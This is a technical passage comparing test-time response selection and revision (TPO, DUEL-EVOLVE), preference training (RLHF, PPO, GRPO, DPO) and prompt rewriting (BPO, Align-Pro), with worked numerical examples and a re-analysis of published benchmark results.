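All of these methods return one of the sampled responses. Response revision uses preferences to write new ones. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, describe a method, TPO, that needs a frozen model and a reward model:

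1. The frozen model writes five responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The frozen model reads the best and the worst, labelled "chosen" and "rejected", and explains the strengths and weaknesses of each.
3. It turns this criticism into suggestions for improving the chosen response.
4. It follows the suggestions to write five new responses, which the reward model scores and adds to the earlier ones.
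5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with the best and worst responses so far. At the end, TPO returns the highest-scoring response from any round.

Li and colleagues normally use two rounds of revision, which makes 15 responses in all. They call the criticism a "textual loss" and the suggestions a "textual gradient", by analogy with the loss and gradient used to adjust a model's weights during training.

In one TPO example, the question is how to get water in the desert. The chosen response describes five methods, including wells and fog nets, and the rejected one mentions two in a single sentence. The criticism identifies detail as the chosen response's strength, and the suggestions that follow are to add real examples, the drawbacks of each method, practical tips and sources. The rewritten response adds Bedouin wells, Saudi desalination and advice on saving water, but no sources. No step in TPO checks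 whether the new examples are true.

The request for criticism contains only the question and the two labelled responses, not the reward model's scores, so the frozen model has to guess why one response scored higher than the other. A person could therefore take the reward model's place, though Li and colleagues did not try it. If her choices were consistent, the travel agent could find the best and worst of the first five responses in six comparisons. The model might then guess that she liked the list because of its format, or because it named the nightclubs, and she could tell which from the next five responses.

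To test whether the preference adds anything to self-criticism, Li and colleagues had the model criticise and rewrite its best response without seeing a rejected one. This helped less than TPO from the second round onwards. It did little for models that had already had preference training, whereas TPO improved those too.

### Revision against trained models

They then compared revision with training on feedback from the same reward model. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had learned to follow instructions from written examples but had no preference training. For one comparison, they trained this model with DPO on about 64,000 examples, using the reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. They also included Instruct, Meta's own preference-trained version.

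| Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Instruct | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| No preference training, with TPO (2 rounds, 5 responses each) | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| No preference training, with TPO (5 rounds, 20 responses each) | 55.7 | 37.8 | 77.5 | 71.8 |

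AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often an LLM judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The length-controlled figure corrects for LLM judges' tendency to favour longer answers. The MATH-500 score is the percentage of 500 mathematics problems the model solves.

With two rounds of TPO, the model without preference training beat the DPO version on every benchmark. But its lead on AlpacaEval falls from 17.4 points to 0.7 after correcting for length, so most of that lead seems to come from longer answers, as the desert example suggests. The Arena-Hard scores here aren't corrected for length, so the 19-point lead there may be inflated too. A judge's preference for longer answers can't explain the mathematics result, where TPO raised accuracy from 61.8% to 71.2% and DPO only to 63.4%.

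TPO had an advantage in these tests, though, because it produced 15 responses to each question and used a reward model to choose among them, while the trained models produced only one. A fairer comparison would also generate 15 responses from the DPO model and use the same reward model to pick the best. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of TPO's lead comes from revision rather than from having more attempts.

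Li and colleagues also applied two rounds of TPO to Instruct. It scored 69.5 on Arena-Hard and 71.6 on MATH-500, almost the same as the model without preference training scored with TPO. On length-controlled AlpacaEval it scored 39.1, compared with 33.0 for the other model. Preference training therefore still helped on one of the three benchmarks, and the two methods can be used together.

Whether DPO or TPO uses less computation depends on how many questions people will ask. Li and colleagues estimate that DPO training took 72,840 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations) and that TPO takes about 9.3 per question. Training happens once, but TPO has to run again for every question, so the computation they describe as negligible adds up. After about 7,800 questions, TPO has used as much as the training did. The true break-even point is somewhat later, because the trained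 model also uses some computation to answer. At 20 questions a day, the travel agent would take more than a year to reach it, while a popular chatbot would pass it almost immediately.

### A model that judges its own responses

TPO needs a trained reward model. *DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same model to write and compare responses. The method resembles PDO, which uses an LLM judge to search for prompts, but DUEL-EVOLVE searches for the answer to a single question.

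The algorithm starts with a pool of answers and has a language model compare them in pairs. The language model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the algorithm ignores the result if the verdict changes. After each batch of comparisons, the algorithm fits a Bradley-Terry-Luce model to estimate each answer's score and margin of error. It then uses Thompson sampling to choose which answers to compare next and which to use as "parents" for new ones. The language model reads several parents with their estimated scores, looks for mistakes and writes improved answers, which join the pool. The algorithm drops answers that are clearly worse than the leader.

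Karlekar and colleagues tried this on 150 multiple-choice problems from MathBench, ranging from middle school to college level, using the small Gemma 3 4B model. The answers it rated highest were correct on 57% of the problems at first, 90% after 10 generations and 94% after 150. The next best method, Feedback Descent, which revises one leading answer at a time instead of keeping a pool, finished at least 20 points lower.

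Best-of-n with the same self-comparisons also did much worse on these problems. Each problem has only four answer options, so a large pool of responses will often include the right one. If it did here, best-of-n failed mainly because the self-comparisons didn't select the right answer, and revision may have helped by making the reasoning easier to judge.

The second test used 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. After 200 generations, DUEL-EVOLVE solved 37.4% of the problems, over 12 percentage points more than the other iterative methods, though best-of-n came closer. The model could see how each program did on a few public tests, so this result is weaker evidence for self-judgement alone than the MathBench result.

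One of the methods DUEL-EVOLVE beat was GEPA, a prompt optimiser, even though GEPA had access to correct answers and DUEL-EVOLVE did not. On MathBench, GEPA's final prompt included formulas for electrical circuits and the rules of craps, a dice game. Karlekar and colleagues think the prompt had overfitted to the problems used to develop it. However, GEPA's prompt can be reused on later questions, while DUEL-EVOLVE wrote 12 new answers per generation for each problem, or 1,800 over the whole run. About 90% of the improvement came in the first 10 generations, so stopping there would have avoided most of the computation, but it would still have required about 120 answers to each multiple-choice question, plus the comparisons.

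The method works only if the model tends to prefer better answers. Repeated comparisons can average out random mistakes, but they make a consistent mistake worse. If a judge picks the right answer 40% of the time because a wrong answer sounds more confident, a majority vote over 25 independent comparisons picks it only about 15% of the time. Swapping the order removes answers that won because of their position, but does not correct a preference for confidence. This risk applies to MathBench, where the judge's criterion is the "most convincing reasoning".

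Karlekar and colleagues expect such biases to matter more in open-ended tasks such as summaries and dialogue, where quality is partly a matter of taste. The travel agent's question is also open-ended and, as with PDO, the judge doesn't know her taste.

### When to select and when to revise

Selection can't return a response that the model never wrote. If one answer in 20 is a numbered list, a pool of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one. If only one in 1,000 is a list, the chance falls to 5%, and the pool would need about 3,000 answers to raise it to 95%. Sampling with more randomness can help by making the responses more varied. Karlekar and colleagues increased the randomness on the programming problems to avoid duplicates, and they think this is why best-of-n did relatively well there.

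Revision can reach a rare response sooner because each round starts from the best one so far. With 15 responses per question, TPO beat the best of 30 in 65.2% of comparisons and the best of 60 in 57.5%, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-4 may again have favoured longer answers, and the count of 15 leaves out the criticism and suggestions that the model also wrote. Adding rounds used samples more efficiently than enlarging them. Four rounds of five responses scored about as well with the reward model as two rounds of fifteen, but required 25 responses instead of 45, including the first batch. Revision takes longer, though, because a program must finish each round before starting the next, whereas it can sample a whole pool at once.

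Revision also requires a model that can use criticism well. When Li and colleagues ran TPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct, the average score of its responses fell from round to round, while the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small improved. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model also improved under DUEL-EVOLVE. Gemma worked on problems with definite answers and received several scored attempts at once, which may be easier to use than general advice about a conversation.

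TPO keeps its first five responses and returns the response from any round that the reward model scores highest. Bad revisions therefore waste computation but cannot lower the final score below that of best-of-5. However, the reward model can be wrong, and both selection and revision then favour responses that score well because of its errors.

The travel agent can usually decide whether to select or revise by looking at a small pool of answers. If one is nearly what she wants, she should select it. If they all have the same fault, such as leaving out prices, another fifty will probably have it too, so she would do better to revise one than to generate more.

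## Training the model on preferences, and how close a better prompt can come

Selection and revision start over with every question. The company that runs the travel agent's model could instead use preference training to improve the model's first answer.

The best-known method is RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, describe the usual procedure:

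1. The company trains the model on examples of good responses, which teaches it to follow instructions. The result is the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. The starting model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.
3. The company trains a reward model $r$ on these choices.
4. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

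For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$, step 3 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the same Bradley-Terry-Luce loss that APOHF uses for prompts, without the term that penalises large weights. The network is much bigger, though, and is often a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

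Step 4 has a penalty built in:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and is zero if they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model may end up giving one high-scoring answer every time.

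### How PPO changes the weights

A response is a series of discrete words, so the company can't calculate directly how a small change in the weights would change its score. It has to sample responses and see how they do. The standard algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A separate network called the critic predicts the score to expect, and the *advantage* $A$ is how much better or worse the response turned out. PPO then maximises

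$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(wA,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

where $w$ is the new probability of a word divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a word with a probability of 0.10 led to a better score than expected, raising its probability above 0.12 earns nothing more. The model has to write new responses before it can move further, so one lucky batch can't change it very much.

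PPO takes a lot of computation because it uses four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the critic. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several later algorithms that do without the critic. One of them is GRPO, which *RLHF* (Sharma, Mehta and Raina, 2025) describes in detail. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores them. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

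### The best possible result of RLHF

The penalised objective has an exact solution, whichever algorithm the company uses to look for it:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

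Suppose the model can give only three answers to the Atlantic City question. A detailed list is worth 1 to the travel agent, a bare list 0.5 and a single paragraph 0. With her original prompt, the model gives these answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so an answer is worth 0.30 on average.

If $\beta$ is 0.25, the factors are $e^4$ (about 55) for the detailed list, $e^2$ (about 7.4) for the bare list and 1 for the paragraph. After dividing by $Z$, the probabilities are 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06, and the average rises to 0.78. The average depends heavily on $\beta$, ranging from only 0.42 when $\beta$ is 1 to 0.99 when it is 0.1.

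These figures assume that the reward model has learned the agent's values exactly and that training reaches the optimum. In practice neither is guaranteed.

### How DPO reaches the same target

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real model, because the sum covers every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

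The Bradley-Terry-Luce model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. In the example, the probability of the detailed list went from 0.1 to 0.61, and $0.25\log(0.61/0.1)$ is 0.45. The probability of the paragraph went from 0.5 to 0.06, which gives −0.55. The difference is 1.0, which equals the difference in what the two answers are worth to the agent. Someone could recover this difference by seeing only the probabilities before and after training.

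DPO therefore skips the reward model and fits the language model's own probabilities to the choices. Let $q_\theta(y)$ stand for the fraction $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, which is a response's current probability divided by its probability under the starting model. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log q_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log q_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

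- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- The fraction for $y_w$ shows how much more probable the preferred response has become since the start. The fraction for $y_l$ does the same for the dispreferred response.
- Multiplied by $\beta$, the logarithm of each fraction acts as that response's reward. Subtracting one from the other gives the reward gap that the model currently implies.
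- The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap into the probability that a person would choose $y_w$, and the loss is small when this probability is high.
- $\beta$ has the same role as in RLHF. A low value means the probabilities have to move a long way before the implied gap is large.

When training begins, both fractions are 1 and the loss for each pair is 0.69. If the preferred response becomes twice as probable and the dispreferred response half as probable, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\beta$ at 1 but only to 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can also fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the probability of $y_l$ falls by a larger factor.

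Each training step gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization" (2023) tested models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting, and human judges preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time. On a task that rewarded positive film reviews, DPO got more reward for a given amount of drift from the starting model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The two methods have the same optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it on that task. The result reflects how hard PPO was to run with those settings, and better tuning might have helped.

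Later theory shows that the equivalence has limits. The derivation assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities, but a real network uses the same weights for every response, so it can't always raise one response's probability without affecting others. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO finds the RLHF optimum if the model can express the true reward through its probabilities, and is unreliable otherwise. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that if the language model is too limited to represent the optimum, RLHF can do strictly better than DPO, and collecting new preferences during DPO training doesn't close the gap. If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF loses information in step 3 that DPO keeps.

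### Putting a rewriter in front of a frozen model

The travel agent can't do any of this herself. She could, however, put a trained rewriter like BPO in front of the frozen model, and Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, ask how close that can come to RLHF. If the rewriter turns prompt $x$ into $x'$ with probability $\rho(x'|x)$, and $\pi_F$ is the frozen model, the probability of response $y$ is

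$$\tilde\pi_\rho(y|x)=\sum_{x'}\rho(x'|x)\,\pi_F(y|x')$$

So the combined system is a weighted mixture of the ways the frozen model responds to different prompts. The average reward of a mixture can't exceed that of its best component, which means no rewriter can do better than one that always chooses the best rewrite for each question.

Let $J$ stand for the average reward, without any penalty for drifting. Trivedi and colleagues split the rewriter's shortfall against RLHF into two parts:

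$$J(\pi^*)-J(\tilde\pi_\rho)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_F)}_{\Delta_1}+\underbrace{J(\pi_F)-J(\tilde\pi_\rho)}_{\Delta_2}$$

$\Delta_1$ is the gain from RLHF over the frozen model with the original prompt, and it doesn't depend on the rewriter. $\Delta_2$ is the loss from using the rewriter instead of the original prompt, so it is negative if rewriting helps.

$\Delta_1$ is a disadvantage of prompting, but a sufficiently negative $\Delta_2$ can cancel it. Suppose the travel agent has two possible rewrites. The better one gives the three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, for an average of 0.55, and the weaker one gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for an average of 0.35. With $\beta$ at 0.25, $\Delta_1$ is 0.48. Always using the better rewrite makes $\Delta_2$ equal to −0.25, which cancels about half of the disadvantage.

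To train the rewriter, Trivedi and colleagues use the RLHF objective again, with prompts in place of responses. They reward a rewrite for the answers it produces, judged as answers to the original question, and penalise the rewriter for drifting from a starting version, $\rho_{\text{sft}}$. The best solution has a familiar form:

$$\rho^*(x'|x)\propto\rho_{\text{sft}}(x'|x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,x')/\lambda\big)$$

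$R(x,x')$ is the average reward of the frozen model's answers to $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for drifting from the starting rewriter. The rewriter stays as it was if $\lambda$ is very high, and almost always picks the rewrite with the highest average reward if $\lambda$ is very low. Suppose the agent's starting rewriter uses each of two rewrites half the time, for an average reward of 0.45. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the best rewriter uses the better rewrite 88% of the time and averages 0.53.

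### What the Align-Pro theorem proves

The paper's main result, Theorem 6.1, limits how far this rewriter can fall short of the RLHF optimum:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\tilde\pi_{\rho^*})\;\le\; r_{\max}\mathbb{E}\big[d_{TV}(\pi^*(\cdot|x),\pi_F(\cdot|x))\big]+r_{\max}\mathbb{E}\big[d_{TV}(\pi_F(\cdot|x),\pi_F(\cdot|x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\Vert\rho_{\text{sft}})\big]$$

$r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The three terms measure different things:

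- *The distance to RLHF* compares the trained model with the frozen one on the original prompt. In the example, 51% of the probability moves, so this term is 0.51.
- *The effect of starting to rewrite* measures how much the frozen model's answers change when the starting rewriter supplies the prompt. The better rewrite moves 30% of the probability and the weaker one 10%, which averages 0.20.
- *The training of the rewriter* is $\lambda$ times its drift from the starting version, which the theorem subtracts. Here it comes to 0.03.

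The bound is therefore 0.51 + 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.68. The true shortfall is 0.78 − 0.53, or 0.25.

This is an upper bound, so it rules out a shortfall larger than 0.68 but doesn't prove that there is any shortfall. Proving that prompting must fall short would require a lower bound, which Trivedi and colleagues leave for future work. With $\beta$ at 1 instead of 0.25, the bound is 0.32, yet the rewriter's average of 0.53 is higher than RLHF's 0.42.

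Much of the looseness arises because the proof treats every change in the answers as if it might make them worse. The starting rewriter improved the average by 0.15, but the theorem allows for a loss of 0.20. Trivedi and colleagues recommend keeping this term small. It is zero if the starting rewriter always leaves the prompt unchanged, but then the formula for $\rho^*$ also gives every other prompt a probability of zero, so the rewriter can never improve anything.

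The subtracted term looks like a way to make the shortfall as small as one likes, by letting the rewriter drift further. Trivedi and colleagues write that a drift equal to the two distance terms divided by $\lambda$ "can be sufficient" for performance similar to RLHF. But nobody can choose the drift freely. The starting rewriter is always an available solution and has no penalty, so the trained one must gain at least enough reward to pay for its own drift:

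$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\Vert\rho_{\text{sft}})\;\le\;J(\tilde\pi_{\rho^*})-J(\tilde\pi_{\rho_{\text{sft}}})$$

In the example, the gain is 0.08 and the subtracted term is 0.03. The term never exceeds about 0.034 for any $\lambda$, because raising $\lambda$ makes the rewriter drift less and lowering it gives the drift less weight. It would have to reach 0.71 to bring the bound to zero. The term therefore reflects an improvement that training has already found and can't create one that the available rewrites don't allow.

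The survey by Sharma and colleagues adds the drift term in the bound instead of subtracting it, and reports that Align-Pro reaches 92% of RLHF's win rate on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither the bound nor the result matches the Align-Pro paper, whose frozen models have 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Why a prompted model can beat the RLHF optimum

The travel agent's better prompt can beat the optimum $\pi^*$ on $J$ because $J$ measures reward alone, whereas $\pi^*$ maximises reward minus a drift penalty that doesn't apply to the prompt. At $\beta=1$, the company has chosen to accept a lower reward to stay close to the starting model.

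If the KL penalty were subtracted from the better prompt's average reward, with $\beta$ at 1, the prompt would score 0.55 − 0.26 = 0.29, where 0.26 is the KL divergence of its answers from those to the original prompt. The RLHF optimum scores 0.36 on the same measure, and by definition no prompt can score higher. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, the RLHF optimum has almost the same KL divergence and average reward (0.55) as the better prompt.

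Whether the penalty for drifting should also apply to a prompt depends on the penalty's purpose. If the company worries that the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar responses, that worry also applies when a new prompt produces them. If it wants the model to keep its usual behaviour for other users, a prompt that only the travel agent uses does no harm. In either case, a claim that prompting matched RLHF means little unless we know how far the company allowed the trained model to drift.

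### Choosing among answers, changing the prompt or training

The example can also include best-of-n selection, again with the original prompt. If the travel agent samples four answers and always picks the best, she has a 34% chance of getting at least one detailed list and a 6% chance that all four are paragraphs. Otherwise her best answer is a bare list. Her average is 0.64 with four answers and 0.78 with eight, the same as RLHF with $\beta$ at 0.25.

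Now suppose her customers read only Portuguese, so the answer worth 1 is a detailed list in Portuguese. The model hardly ever writes one in reply to an English question that doesn't ask for Portuguese. Let the probability of that answer under the original prompt be 0.0001, with 0.4999 for the answer worth 0.5 and 0.5 for the worthless one. The better prompt asks for Portuguese, and its probabilities are the same as before.

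| Average value of the answer | Best answer has a 10% chance | Best answer has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one answer | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Better prompt, one answer | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Original prompt, best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| RLHF optimum, original prompt, β = 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Better prompt, best of 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| RLHF optimum, better prompt, β = 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

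When the best answer has a 10% chance, training beats selection, and selection beats the better prompt. When it has a 0.01% chance, the better prompt does best and training does worst. Selection then mostly finds the second-best answer, and the agent would need more than a thousand samples per question to match the better prompt.

The starting model limits how far RLHF can raise the probability of an answer. With rewards between 0 and 1, RLHF can multiply the odds of the best answer against the worst by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 55 here. That is enough to raise an answer's probability from 10% to 61%, but only from 0.01% to 0.13%. A prompt has no such limit. A few words can make a response in Portuguese almost certain, because the model can already follow that request.

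The company could lower $\beta$. At 0.1 the average rises only to 0.51, but at 0.05 it reaches 0.91. These values come from the formula, and training may not reach them, because the model has to produce the answer before training can reinforce it. If the company collects 1,000 pairs from the starting model, there is about an 18% chance that any of the 2,000 responses is the Portuguese list. If none is, neither the reward model nor DPO gets any direct evidence that people prefer that list.

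A better remedy is to change the starting point. Rafailov and colleagues did something similar when their preference data came from an unknown model. They first trained their own model to imitate the preferred responses, which made those responses more probable, and then ran DPO. The company could also collect its pairs using the better prompt. The last row of the table assumes that it starts training with that prompt and measures the penalty from the model's answers to it.

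The bottom two rows depend on the better prompt, so the prompt does not always compete with the other methods. Finding a better prompt first makes selection and training more effective, and the benefit here is largest when good answers are rare under the original prompt.

### Behaviour that no prompt can produce

The example assumed that a good rewrite exists, but sometimes none does. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search within the model's "reachable set", the behaviour that some prompt can produce, and fine-tuning as a change to that set.

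Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, using models small enough to compare with the mathematically best predictor. They trained networks to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. A network trained this way learns to estimate a coin's bias from the flips it has seen. A prompt here is a short run of flips placed before the real sequence.

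The goal was for the networks to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Their training included such coins, so in theory a long enough prompt can convey the bias to any precision. Six flips aren't enough, because the best estimate is 25% after one head and 12.5% after none. An exhaustive search found no run of six flips that gave optimal predictions, but a *soft prompt*, which feeds the network six tuned lists of numbers instead of flips, did. Most ways of tuning the weights also performed very well.

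The other target was a mixture in which each sequence comes from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, with equal probability. No prompt of either kind was optimal. Lengthening the soft prompt from 6 to 25 positions didn't fix this, but tuning all the weights did. A run of flips can make the network predict as if the coin is probably near 20%, near 50% or near 80%, but no run can make it predict as if the coin must be either 20% or 80%.

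Genewein and colleagues add that a prompt may not be able to produce behaviour substantially different from anything in the training data. They admit that it is hard to know what counts as different for a large language model, because its training data covers so much. A numbered list about Atlantic City certainly wouldn't count, but a private code that the agent's company invented last week might. Even then, the model could perhaps follow the code if the prompt explained the rules.

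*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a stricter result for an artificial case. It constructs a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, and a dataset of two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make the network reproduce. Changing the weights of one part of the network is enough to fit both.

These limits apply to what prompts can do in principle, and none of the experiments used preference feedback, so we can't infer from them how often a person's preferences fall outside what a modern model can do when asked. This seems unlikely to happen often with format, tone or length.

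Training can sometimes reproduce the effect of a prompt. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested this on 200 school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The model solved 40.8% of them from the bare question and 59.0% with the phrase "Let's think step by step." After an update to its weights, it solved 59.1% from the bare question, and adding the phrase no longer helped. Putting sixteen worked solutions in the prompt still gave a better result, 67.4%, so the update did not provide all the benefit that a prompt can.

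Genewein and colleagues give two reasons to optimise prompts even if changing the weights can do everything a prompt can and more. Weight changes can make a model worse at its earlier tasks unless someone keeps the original weights, and what a model learns from its prompt sometimes generalises better than what it learns through its weights. The wider range of behaviour that weight changes can reach is an advantage only if training finds the right behaviour from the feedback available.

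## Experiments that compare the approaches

Only experiments can show how often training finds the right behaviour, or how far a better prompt would get with the same feedback. Cheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 by comparing their prompt rewriter, BPO, with PPO and DPO.

### A prompt rewriter against PPO and DPO

Their test model was Vicuna, an open chatbot model of the time, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each with PPO and another with DPO, then put BPO in front of the original model and in front of the trained copies. GPT-4 compared the answers on four sets of questions, seeing each pair in random order. These are the win-rate differences in percentage points:

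| Comparison | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| BPO against the original model | +18.5 | +13.1 |
| PPO against the original model | +7.0 | +8.7 |
| DPO against the original model | +20.4 | +18.1 |
| BPO with DPO against the original model | +29.1 | +32.9 |
| BPO against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| BPO with DPO against DPO alone | +12.8 | +11.2 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that BPO outperforms both PPO and DPO. For DPO, the conclusion rests on leads of 0.2 and 0.9 points, which are again plain averages of the four test sets, whatever their size. To count every question equally, one can turn the percentages back into numbers of wins:

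| Test set | Questions | 7B: BPO wins / DPO wins | 13B: BPO wins / DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Eval | 80 | 43 / 34 | 43 / 35 |
| Self-Instruct Eval | 252 | 101 / 130 | 111 / 120 |
| Dolly Eval | 200 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 100 |
| BPO-test Eval | 200 | 90 / 88 | 86 / 82 |
| All | 732 | 324 / 342 | 330 / 337 |

BPO is now behind by 18 of 732 questions (2.5 points) on the 7B model and by 7 questions (1.0 points) on the 13B model.

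These deficits are no more meaningful than the original leads, because with 732 questions, chance alone could easily move the difference by 7 points in either direction. When Claude was the judge, BPO led by 1.2 and 1.4 points on the plain averages. Weighting every question equally changes these to a 0.8-point lead and a 0.3-point deficit. BPO and DPO tied, and which one appears ahead depends on the judge and the averaging method.

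The evidence for the other results is stronger. Counting every question equally, BPO beats PPO by 11.2 points on the 7B model and 6.8 on the 13B model, although chance could just barely explain the smaller lead. BPO with DPO beats DPO alone by 9 to 10 points at both sizes, more than chance would usually produce. So a company that has already trained its model can still gain from better prompts.

Which method looks better also depends on what it is compared with. DPO beat the original model by more than BPO did at both model sizes, but BPO came out slightly ahead when GPT-4 compared the two directly.

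The use of GPT-4 as the judge may have helped BPO on open-ended questions. BPO led DPO on Vicuna Eval at both model sizes and trailed it on Self-Instruct Eval, whose requests are more specific. GPT-4's instructions were to ignore length but consider depth and level of detail. Cheng and colleagues examined 500 of BPO's rewrites and found that common changes included asking for explanations and adding points to cover. Prompts rewritten this way are likely to produce more detailed answers, whether or not the user wants the detail.

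### What each method learned from

PPO's data closely matched BPO's, which makes the two methods easier to compare. PPO used 16,000 examples from the same four datasets that supplied BPO's 14,000 pairs of prompts.

BPO still got more information from each preference, because ChatGPT had turned it into an improved prompt. PPO received only a score from a reward model, which agreed with held-out preferences from the same datasets 80% of the time. To make the comparison fairer, ChatGPT could also have written improved responses for the trained model to imitate. PPO also made only one pass over the data, the recommended setting in its software, so BPO may have beaten a fairly weak version of PPO.

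Cheng and colleagues don't describe the data they used for DPO. The tie could mean that the two methods use preferences equally well, or that one of them had more or better preferences to learn from.

BPO also took more computation to run than DPO. Its rewriter has 7 billion parameters, as many as the smaller Vicuna model, so each answer from that model required running two models of that size instead of one. A rewritten prompt is usually shorter than an answer, so the total computation was probably less than double. But the extra computation could have been used to generate some additional DPO responses to choose from.

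Better prompts can also produce better training data. Cheng and colleagues used BPO to rewrite the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public training set, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answer the new versions. They then trained Llama models on the result. GPT-4 preferred these models to ones trained on the original Alpaca, by 26.7 points at 7B and 53.8 at 13B. Models trained on only 1,000 of the new examples still beat those trained on the full original set, by 22.4 and 36.5 points. The Llama models learned by imitating the examples and did not use preferences directly, so the experiment compares two training sets rather than comparing prompting with preference training. It does support using a good prompt to generate responses before training on them.

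### Align-Pro in practice

Align-Pro proves a limit on how far a trained prompt rewriter can fall short of RLHF. Trivedi and colleagues also ran experiments, but most of their published numbers compare the rewriter with something other than RLHF.

The experiments tested two small models trained as rewriters with PPO, Phi-3.5-Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on questions from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Orca. For each combination, GPT-4 compared 100 answers with the frozen model's answers to the original prompts.

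| Rewriter and frozen model | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 with Llama 3.1 8B | 60 / 24 | 46 / 37 | 63 / 26 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B with Llama 3.1 8B | 65 / 23 | 67 / 23 | 63 / 30 |
| Phi-3.5 with Qwen 2.5 7B | 59 / 27 | 58 / 27 | 46 / 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B with Qwen 2.5 7B | 56 / 30 | 59 / 25 | 59 / 27 |

Each cell gives the rewriter's wins and then its losses. It won eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied the other, with an average lead of about 30 points. (The text of the paper names Llama 3.1 8B as both frozen models, while its table lists Qwen 2.5 7B as the second. The text is probably wrong, since testing the same model twice would serve no purpose.)

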